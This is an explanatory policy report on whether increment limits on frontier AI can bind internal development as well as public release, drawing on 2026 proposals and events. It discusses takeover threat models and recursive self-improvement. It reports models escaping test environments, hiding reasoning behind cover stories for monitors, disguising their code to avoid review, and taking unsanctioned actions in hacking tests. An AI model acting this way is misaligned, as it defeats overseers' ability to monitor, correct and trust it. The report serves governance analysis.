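# Whether limits on the step between AI models can bind internal development as well as public release

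## What increment limits are and where in a model's life they can apply

An increment limit is a rule that caps how much more capable each new AI model may be than the last, or that sets a minimum time between one model and the next. Its advocates want safety researchers and society to have time to adjust to each step before the next. Most people first encounter a model when a company releases it, but the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before the public can use them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), and companies may never release some of their most capable systems. This raises the question of whether an increment limit would bind a model that its developer never releases.

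Whether an increment limit binds internal development depends on which event the rule counts. It could count releases, training runs, or the first day a company's own staff use a model for work.

### A cap on the gain, or a minimum interval

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-written by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests a simple cap on the gain, in which developers could agree to let capability at the frontier grow only at a certain rate per year. The frontier is the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier model is one at or near it. The paper gives no figure for the rate, and applying such a cap would also require a scale for measuring capability, such as a single index built from many tests.

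Enforcing a minimum interval between releases requires little more than tracking dates. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that every leading company delay its next frontier release by two weeks, and that the required gap then grow by two weeks after each release, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. It defines a frontier release as the first public deployment of a model above an agreed threshold, so a model that a company keeps internal doesn't start a waiting period.

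The two forms behave differently when they apply only to release. Suppose a company builds a better model every two months. Under a six-month interval between releases, the public gets every third model, and each public step is three times as large as an internal one. Under a cap that lets the public version advance by one internal step every six months, the public steps stay small, but the internal-public gap, which is the distance between the company's best model and the best one the public can use, grows by two steps every six months. Neither rule directly changes how often the company builds a better model.

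### From pretraining to public release

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three phases. It describes containing models in sealed test environments during research, testing and closely monitoring them during internal deployment, and guarding against misuse once outsiders have access. A finer division helps here because limits can apply at several points within each phase.

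Life begins with pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict text and other data. This takes a great deal of compute, the field's word for the computing power that trains, tests or runs models. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A limit at this point can cap the size of the run. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from spring 2023, proposes that the largest run grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is 58 percent, or a doubling every 18 months. The actual trend was 0.5 orders of magnitude, roughly a tripling every year. With 2022 as the base, the ceiling for any year t is

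10^(24 + 0.2 × (t − 2022)) FLOP.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under this formula the company would have had to wait until March 2029. The proposal also accounts for more efficient methods, which could otherwise let developers get around the rule by getting more out of the same compute. If researchers find a method that halves the compute needed for a given test score, every FLOP spent with that method counts twice.

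A developer under a pretraining limit may still improve its existing models and use them for any purpose, including research on the next model. For example, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks but did not stop its research and development, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

After pretraining, developers train the raw network further to make it useful. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that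 a stated activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

OpenAI had by then voluntarily stopped some training. In July 2026 it paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the compute "moved rather than stopped". In August the company paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources toward safety. A limit on one kind of training frees chips for other work, so its effect depends partly on what that work is.

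Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved along the way. Each checkpoint is a working model, so it is hard to define "the next model". A rule that counts only models with a name and a launch date would let staff move to a slightly better checkpoint every week without any of those steps counting. Lifland estimates what a wait before research use would achieve, and "generously" assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement.

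Safety testing overlaps with all of this. The developer, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do and how it behaves. Some of those outsiders are embedded evaluators, who have nearly as much access to the company as an employee. A limit at this stage keeps the model from moving to the next stage until it passes, though the developer may keep running it in tests and may start building another. Rules that apply at other stages have to specify whether testing counts as use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, proposes ideally exempting testing, safety research and monitoring, but dropping the exemptions if they make the rule too complex or too easy to game.

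Internal deployment begins when a developer starts using its own model for real work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They report that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before outsiders could use it. More recently, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Internal versions can also differ from the ones on sale. Stix and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, even harmful ones, and which companies experiment with in research but withhold from the public.

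Three kinds of rule attach to internal deployment:

- A waiting period forbids a stated use of a model for a fixed time after its training.
- A deployment lag restricts AI research to models at least a set number of months old, or to newer ones no more capable than those.
- A freeze bars AI research from using any model above a fixed capability level.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish lags and freezes that cover only the developer's own use from "uniform" ones that cover outside users as well. Under the internal-only version a company may still train a stronger model, test it and sell it. Customers could then have a model before the company's own researchers may work with it, which the AI Futures Project calls a negative internal-public gap and considers good for society's ability to respond.

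A developer may give selected partners access to a model before its general launch, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 note from the AI Futures Project's secondary blog, does not count such access as public deployment. A release limit with the same definition would let a company serve a chosen group indefinitely.

Public release, meaning availability to the general public or to customers at large, is the last point at which a limit can apply. A limit here leaves the developer free to do everything described so far, and some developers might never reach it. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that all of its earlier systems will very likely stay inside the company. A minimum interval between public releases would not apply to the company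 until the project was over.

A research compute cap is another kind of limit, but it has no single place in this sequence. It limits the share of a company's compute that may go to capabilities research, which aims to make future models more capable, as opposed to safer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. The cap would lower the first share and let the company decide which models to train with the rest.

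### A product that can work on its successor

Whether a rule covers unreleased products matters more for AI models than for most other products. Unlike an unsold medicine, which does not help a firm's chemists design the next one, an unreleased AI model can help its developer build a better model. It can write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and these tasks make up much of the work.

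*Beware delaying public deployment* describes a cycle in which a company deploys a model internally, where it can do AI research on its own. The company uses it to develop a more capable model, deploys that one internally too, and repeats the cycle. The company can release models publicly along the way, but the cycle does not require it. This process is called recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) explains as using AI models to design and build the next, more capable generation with little human intervention.

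In a passage that Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum rather than something that either happens or does not. At one end is routine work that models have done for years, such as writing code to filter training data or making calculations on chips more efficient. At the other end, models build their own successors, which build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

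AI development is already some way along that spectrum. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

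Companies have commercial reasons to use their best models for AI research first. Stix and colleagues observe that AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour these companies employ. A company that could replace hundreds of them with the equivalent of tens of millions might earn far more by doing so than by selling access to its models. Selling access also gives rivals the same tool.

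### What became of the 2023 proposals

The idea of limiting growth at the training stage predates most of the work discussed here. In February 2023, OpenAI suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that outside reviewers might one day need to examine a planned system before its training began, and that the leading developers might need to agree on how fast the compute behind new models could grow. OpenAI also expected that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably matter. A month later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

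No such agreement followed. The formula in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* gives a 2026 ceiling of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of what GPT-4 took. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, treats a model as a frontier model only above 10^26 FLOP. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described a decision still to be made about whether to slow the whole field as recursive self-improvement came closer.

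The idea came back in 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, they left the exact threshold open.

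Much of the 2026 debate uses the term "pacing", which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of capability. Participants disagree about where to intervene. Some would limit public releases, since anyone can see when a release happens. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against holding back a release without also slowing development and internal use. Amodei favours a waiting period before a stronger model may help build its successors, while Larsen and Dean would cap the compute for capabilities research. Others would set no fixed step or interval, and would have companies disclose what they are doing and justify each new model on its own merits.

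## The case for setting limits at public release

A regulator can tell whether a company has obeyed a limit on public release without entering its offices, because a release has a date and customers notice at once if the product disappears. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that governments have begun to regulate frontier AI at release, by controlling who receives a finished model and what evidence the developer must produce first.

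An order restricting public release can take effect within hours. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By late that night, the company had cut off every customer. Outsiders would have found it much harder to confirm that Anthropic had stopped using the models for its own research.

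### Misuse, product law and free research

The main argument for setting limits at release is about misuse. Someone who wants an AI model's help to attack a power grid or make a pathogen needs access to the model, and before release only the developer's staff and chosen partners have it, unless someone steals the weights.

Release is also when the developer decides which safeguards the public will face. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error, because it doubts that any developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks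 (prompts that get around its safeguards).

Product law offers a precedent. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Regulators test such products before the public gets them. China already treats AI services this way. Its 2023 rules apply to generative AI offered to the Chinese public and exempt research and internal tools. Hogue-Spears counts 346 services that had filed under these rules by April 2025. A release gate can evidently handle many products without halting an industry.

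The comparison with drugs and aeroplanes is looser than it seems, though, because drug regulators also authorise trials on people, years before any sale, and aviation regulators certify experimental aircraft before test flights. Both step in when a product can first hurt someone, which for an AI model may be before public release.

A release limit also lets developers continue research, including safety research. Staff can study how a stronger model behaves, and look for ways to control it, before millions of people depend on it. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes limits that apply only to public release, but it grants some force to the idea that using a model internally helps its developer judge whether it is aligned, meaning whether it reliably pursues what the developer intends. Its author would still prefer that new models start on work with lower stakes than AI research.

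Holding a model back also keeps it from competitors. Once a model is public, rival developers can use it to automate their research or train their own models on its outputs (distillation). According to the same note, this acceleration of AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of public release, but its guess is that the benefits outweigh it. Developers can reduce the problem by blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun to try.

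### A head start for defenders

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If the people who maintain important software get the model some weeks before everyone else, they can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find with it.

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it shared an earlier Mythos model with selected partners instead of the public. The US government has made a similar argument about its own defences. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's model had to stay restricted until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials who later asked OpenAI to stagger the model's launch believed the delay would let intelligence agencies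 identify threats before criminals and hostile governments had access. An executive order of 2 June had already directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving them up to 30 days' access to a model before its release.

The argument is weaker for biology than for computer security. A few weeks may be enough to patch a server, but Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) expects disease surveillance and stockpiles to take years to build. Amodei adds that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. But as *Beware delaying public deployment* points out, developers can make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving many defenders of a tool they need. A release limit is therefore useful for biological risk mainly because it holds a model back until those refusals work reliably.

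A head start also ends once attackers can get a model elsewhere that matches the one an American company is holding back. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with weights that anyone can download, and Hogue-Spears places it near the top on tests of coding and autonomous computer work.

The most ambitious version of the strategy would never let a public model advance the frontier, and would keep the gap between internal and public models as wide as possible to give defenders the largest advantage. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers this possibly the best approach to catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term. But it would be very expensive, and developers would have to keep it up without a lapse. If a much stronger model became public later, society would have no experience with the models in between. Overall, the note estimates that delaying release helps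 against misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and probably does harm after that.

### What Amodei asked for in June 2026

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains the most prominent proposal for a release gate from the head of an AI company. He wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in those areas. The government could also reverse a release. An OpenAI proposal published eight days earlier gave its evaluator no power to block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

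Anthropic worked out the details in its framework, which accompanied the essay. The duties would fall on companies that develop models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under one suggested design, a government agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required risk report, independent evaluation or system card (a document describing a model's abilities and test results).
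- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic presented all of this as options for lawmakers, and listed ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

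This would give a government the legal means to enforce a minimum interval or a capability cap at release. It would not itself limit the step between models, since a model that passed could be any amount stronger than its predecessor.

The framework gives the agency no power to stop a training run, and it is ambiguous about internal use. Developers would have to publish risk reports every six months, covering any model in internal use that was substantially riskier than the ones on sale. The text uses "deploy" for both internal and external use, so a lawyer could argue that a ban on deployment covers both. But developers would have to publish a system card only when a model becomes generally available, and the essay describes blocking or reversing a "release". The most natural reading is that the public would learn about a dangerous internal model and the government could stop the company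 from selling it, but the company's researchers could keep using it.

### Three releases held back in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios reported that officials had tried and failed to persuade the company to hold off. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department required a licence for any export of the models and for any transfer to a foreign person inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

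A report from Amazon researchers triggered the controls. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

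*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the controls may have delayed internal deployment too, though not development. The order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. The government did not publish it, so it is unclear how many people this affected. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the order as covering any foreign national anywhere in the world, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at the company, was exempt because permanent residents count as "US persons".

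Anthropic never announced that its American staff had stopped using the models, and they presumably had to run Fable 5 to build and test the new classifier. All staff kept access to older models. The evidence therefore supports only a partial interruption of internal use, which depended on staff members' nationality and lasted less than three weeks. It does not show that the order slowed the training of the next model.

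Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that officials cleared a wider launch after technical testing. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

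OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The reported terms concerned customers and did not restrict what OpenAI's own staff could do with the model. The company continued testing it during the preview, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. The public got access 13 days after the first partners, but there is no sign that OpenAI delayed its research.

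In an essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. The pause has no fixed length. Some news reports confused this pause with the six-week delay to the next pretraining run, which the essay also announced. Amodei also wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

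Pausing general release does not by itself stop employees from using the unreleased models. Anthropic restricted one model internally through a separate decision, so it evidently did not expect better misuse classifiers to address the risks inside the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that build and run its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves may slow its capabilities research more than the release pause does.

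### How the argument fares against different dangers

If the main danger is misuse by outsiders, the case for release limits is strong. An unfinished classifier justifies delaying a launch, but it is a poor reason to keep the company's own safety team from working with the model. The argument depends on security, because a model can be stolen before it is released. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if someone can steal or secretly copy it.

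The case is much weaker if the main danger is losing control of a model. Johnson recounts that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and some hacked into real-world systems. A release limit would not have prevented those incidents, because they happened during testing.

Release can still add to this danger. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that keeping a model inside a company provides some margin of safety, because the model would need more capability to seize power from there than after a typical public launch. But the author doubts that anyone could keep such a model internal for long. A model capable of a takeover might also be able to appear safe in tests, and rivalry between companies and countries would add to the pressure to release something so useful.

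A release limit can make the concentration of power worse. While it lasts, the developer and its chosen partners have abilities that nobody else can buy. In the GPT-5.6 preview, the government had a say over each customer, so officials and one company together controlled who could use the strongest model on offer. Amodei worries in the June essay that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. A release limit gives both more control over access, which makes the essay's call for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions very important to the proposal.

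Supporters of release limits also reply that control over sales can influence what a developer does before a sale. Under Anthropic's framework, a company that failed to report on a risky internal model could lose permission to launch its next product. That would be a serious threat to a developer that funds its research with revenue from customers, but not to one with patient investors and nothing to sell, or to one that expected its internal models to be worth more than its products.

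Within months, Amodei's own proposals went beyond limits on release. By November, in the essay announcing Anthropic's pause, he was calling for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also called for mandatory risk assessments of internal training runs and a limit on recursive self-improvement.

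## The case that limits on release alone leave internal development free

Critics of release limits called for earlier checks well before Amodei's proposals moved in that direction. They point out that a company can use a model to build its successor without ever selling it, so a check at release may come after the decisive step. They also worry that slowing releases but not research would leave the public further behind the company each year.

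### How a model inside the company shapes the next one

The most detailed version of the first argument is in *Beware delaying public deployment*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, which published the note. The note's author reduces an AI takeover to two steps that can repeat:

1. A company deploys a model internally and uses it to develop a more capable one.
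2. The company releases the more capable model. If that model has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. Otherwise the company deploys it internally, and the process returns to step 1.

"Takeover" here covers both a model pursuing a goal that no human has and a model acting on behalf of one person or a small group.

The author argues that step 1 has largely settled the outcome by the time of a safety check just before release, because the goals of the model that does the research determine the goals of the model it builds. The catastrophe happens in step 2, but if a company hands all of its AI research to a model that is misaligned, or loyal to only a few people, that model is already in a very strong position before release.

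A model could exert this influence through ordinary research work, such as writing some of its successor's training data, designing the tasks that earn rewards, or programming the safety tests. Companies already delegate some of this work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its strongest models "heavily" for coding, autonomous work and generating data. People still direct and review the work. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The case shows a model trying to evade the kind of check that would have to catch a plan to corrupt a successor, though it falls far short of such a plan.

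The note illustrates the timing with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project. In it, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December of that year Agent-5 is a superintelligence, and company and government leaders defer to it. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030. A safety check in 2030 would be useless, and even a check on Agent-5 would come after Agent-4 had automated the research and built it. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence for the argument.

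The author thinks a model capable of takeover might get past even a good check at release. It could fake good behaviour in tests, benefit from competitive pressure to release it, and anticipate the strategies people would use against it. It might outmanoeuvre them in the political struggle over when to release it. It might also escape from the company and run on computers elsewhere, or someone might steal its weights and release them.

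This part of the argument depends on how well tests work, and there are signs that they are getting less reliable. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or present a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a release check could pass a model it should stop. An internal check would face the same problem, but it would come before the model had spent months working on its successor.

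One reader commented under the note that the risk of takeover is probably much greater from internally deployed models than from released ones. The note assumes that a model would need more capability to take over from inside the company, and therefore places the catastrophe after release. If the commenter is right, a model might take over without ever reaching the release check.

### Dangers that don't wait for a release

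METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a broader version of this case in January 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had itself contributed to the approach it was criticising. Many company safety policies, and much past work by outside evaluators, concentrated on testing models before public release. METR argued that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. It said that testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the people using them.

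METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Thieves could take the model's weights, or the secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, possibly starting during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's hardware. A test shortly before release does little to prevent theft, and it can't prevent misuse by employees or harmful actions by the model that happen before the test.

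A company can end customer misuse by withdrawing the product, and it can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but once a model's weights exist, someone can steal them even if nobody is running the model. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, to avoid building models their safeguards could not handle, and at a minimum to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It still considered testing before release necessary.

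Events in 2026 supported the concern about unintended behaviour. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

Anthropic adopted something close to METR's minimum in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review, the company's first of this kind, before it gave staff wide access to an early version. Early signs in training had suggested that the model was very capable, and Anthropic wanted assurance that it would not damage internal systems. The review was short compared with the months that passed before the public got a model of similar strength. Anthropic also writes that it found problems in its safety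 processes after it had begun using the model internally.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, addressed the research loop and pointed to three differences between internal and public use. Internal models may have weaker safeguards. They may have permission to change code, run commands and use company resources. Companies may also give them work, such as automating research, that they would not give to a product. AI systems could also start using other AI systems, which would leave fewer points at which a person sees what is happening.

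In their loss-of-control scenario, the danger is greatest if one of the models in the loop is a "schemer", a model that covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to work normally. It could gradually establish itself across the company's systems, alter its own training and create hidden copies. People would find it hard to intervene because the cycle would be fast and increasingly opaque.

Stix and colleagues also describe a danger that could arise even if no model were misaligned. A company whose internal models improved very quickly could gain economic and political power without outsiders knowing. In the extreme case, its analytical and strategic abilities could rival those of a sovereign state, without democratic checks. A few people, or even one person, might then use the models to carry out a coup. A release limit would not protect against this, because those people would already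 have access.

### Two steps for the public, six for the company

The second argument concerns the size of the internal-public gap, and some simple arithmetic shows how a release limit can widen it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company and its customers start with the same model. A new rule allows one release every six months, and each release can be at most one step better than the last. The company's researchers complete a step every two months.

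| Months under the rule | Steps completed internally | Steps released | Gap in steps | How long ago the company reached the public's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 months |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 months |
| 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 12 months |
| 24 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 16 months |

After a year the public has two steps and the company has six. The company has obeyed the rule throughout. In general, if an internal step takes *i* months and the rule allows a public step every *r* months, the gap after *t* months is

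*t*/*i* − *t*/*r*.

The gap grows as long as *i* is smaller than *r*. Tightening the rule increases *r*, which widens the gap. Only a change in *i*, the pace of internal work, can keep the gap closed without loosening the rule.

The table assumes a constant internal pace, but the loop described in the previous argument would make each step faster than the last. If every internal step took 10 percent less time than the one before, the company would complete eight steps in the first year, and the gap would be six steps. The real speed-up has to be measured, and Anthropic said that causes other than AI-accelerated research explained the unusual jump to Mythos Preview.

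A wide gap also undermines the purpose of an increment limit. In the illustration, the public adjusts to models that the company surpassed long ago. If the rule lapsed after a year, or if thieves published the company's best model, the public would have to adjust to four steps in one day.

*Beware delaying public deployment* also argues that people who have never used the strongest models will find it harder to understand what is coming and respond to it. It adds that they cannot use those models for technical safety research, working out what is true or coordinating with one another. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the rapid improvement while the public uses models that are months behind, which contributes to the lack of an effective response.

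A company could instead give access only to selected safety researchers, policymakers and businesses. The author guesses that this would miss most of the benefits of public release, because wide use helps reveal what a model can do and makes society aware of it. This argument is plausible but hard to test. Nobody has measured how much more prepared a country is when millions of people have used a model than when a few hundred experts have studied it.

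Companies may widen the gap between their internal and public models even without a rule. AI Frontiers notes that Google's engineers have an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. If a company already wanted to keep its best model to itself, a release limit would give it a respectable reason to do so.

### How far ahead the internal models were in 2026

The best-documented gap between internal use and public release involves Claude Mythos. Anthropic made the first early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced the model and gave some partners access for defensive security work. Anthropic described a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6, its previous best model, and said it was withholding Mythos largely because of its hacking skills. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers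 without human help. Mythos was still unreleased four months after internal use began, a delay that *Beware delaying public deployment* cites as probably too long.

On 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began, however, Anthropic released Fable 5, whose underlying abilities modestly exceed those of Mythos Preview. The public could then use a model of roughly that strength for most purposes, except during the weeks in June when US export controls made it unavailable. The public still lacked comparable access for cybersecurity, because when Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, the system either blocks it or passes it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

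Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and it acknowledges that neither advanced its frontier. Someone who tracked only public releases would have seen modest improvements that spring, while Anthropic's staff had a much stronger model.

Safety was only part of the reason for the delay. *ai 162 visions of mythos* points out that Mythos Preview was also very expensive to run, and that Anthropic was trying to make it more efficient before any general release. It is unclear how much sooner Anthropic would have released the model to the public without safety concerns.

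In August Anthropic disclosed another internal model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and contrasts this with the larger jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which the blogger considers worth several release cycles. But Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

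By November the gap had apparently widened again. Mills reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics.

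These accounts come from anonymous sources and include no measurement of the gap. Some of the models' results are public, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's answer comes closer to the critics' position, because slower releases would not by themselves limit what OpenAI's researchers do with a model.

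The record does not show that companies are keeping models internal for longer over time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before outsiders could use it, which is longer than the 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. But a wait of the same length covers more progress when progress is faster. A four-month wait puts the public two steps behind if a company completes a step every two months, and four steps behind if it completes one every month.

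### Objections to keeping the gap small

*Beware delaying public deployment* describes the help that public release gives to rivals as a serious drawback. This is also an objection to keeping the gap between internal and public models small. Helping rivals brings dangerous models closer and shrinks the leading company's lead, so a small gap might mean a faster race.

Anthropic has tried to address this problem with classifiers in Fable 5 that detect attempts at distillation and requests that would speed up frontier AI development, such as help with pretraining systems or AI chip design. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from building competing models with Claude, but the classifiers also hinder people who would ignore the terms. Anthropic says it does not want to accelerate developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it remains uncertain how serious that risk is.

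For the requests they cover, these classifiers protect the lead but also preserve the gap between internal and public access. Anthropic's own researchers can still use the full model to build its successor, which is the use that worries critics of internal deployment. Restricting customers does not slow that work.

People also disagree about whether a large lead is good. A company far ahead of its rivals can afford to slow down for safety, but it also holds power that nobody else can match. The author sees the shrinking lead as a drawback and the wider spread of power as a benefit, and on balance favours release. Someone who trusted the leading company more, or its competitors less, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

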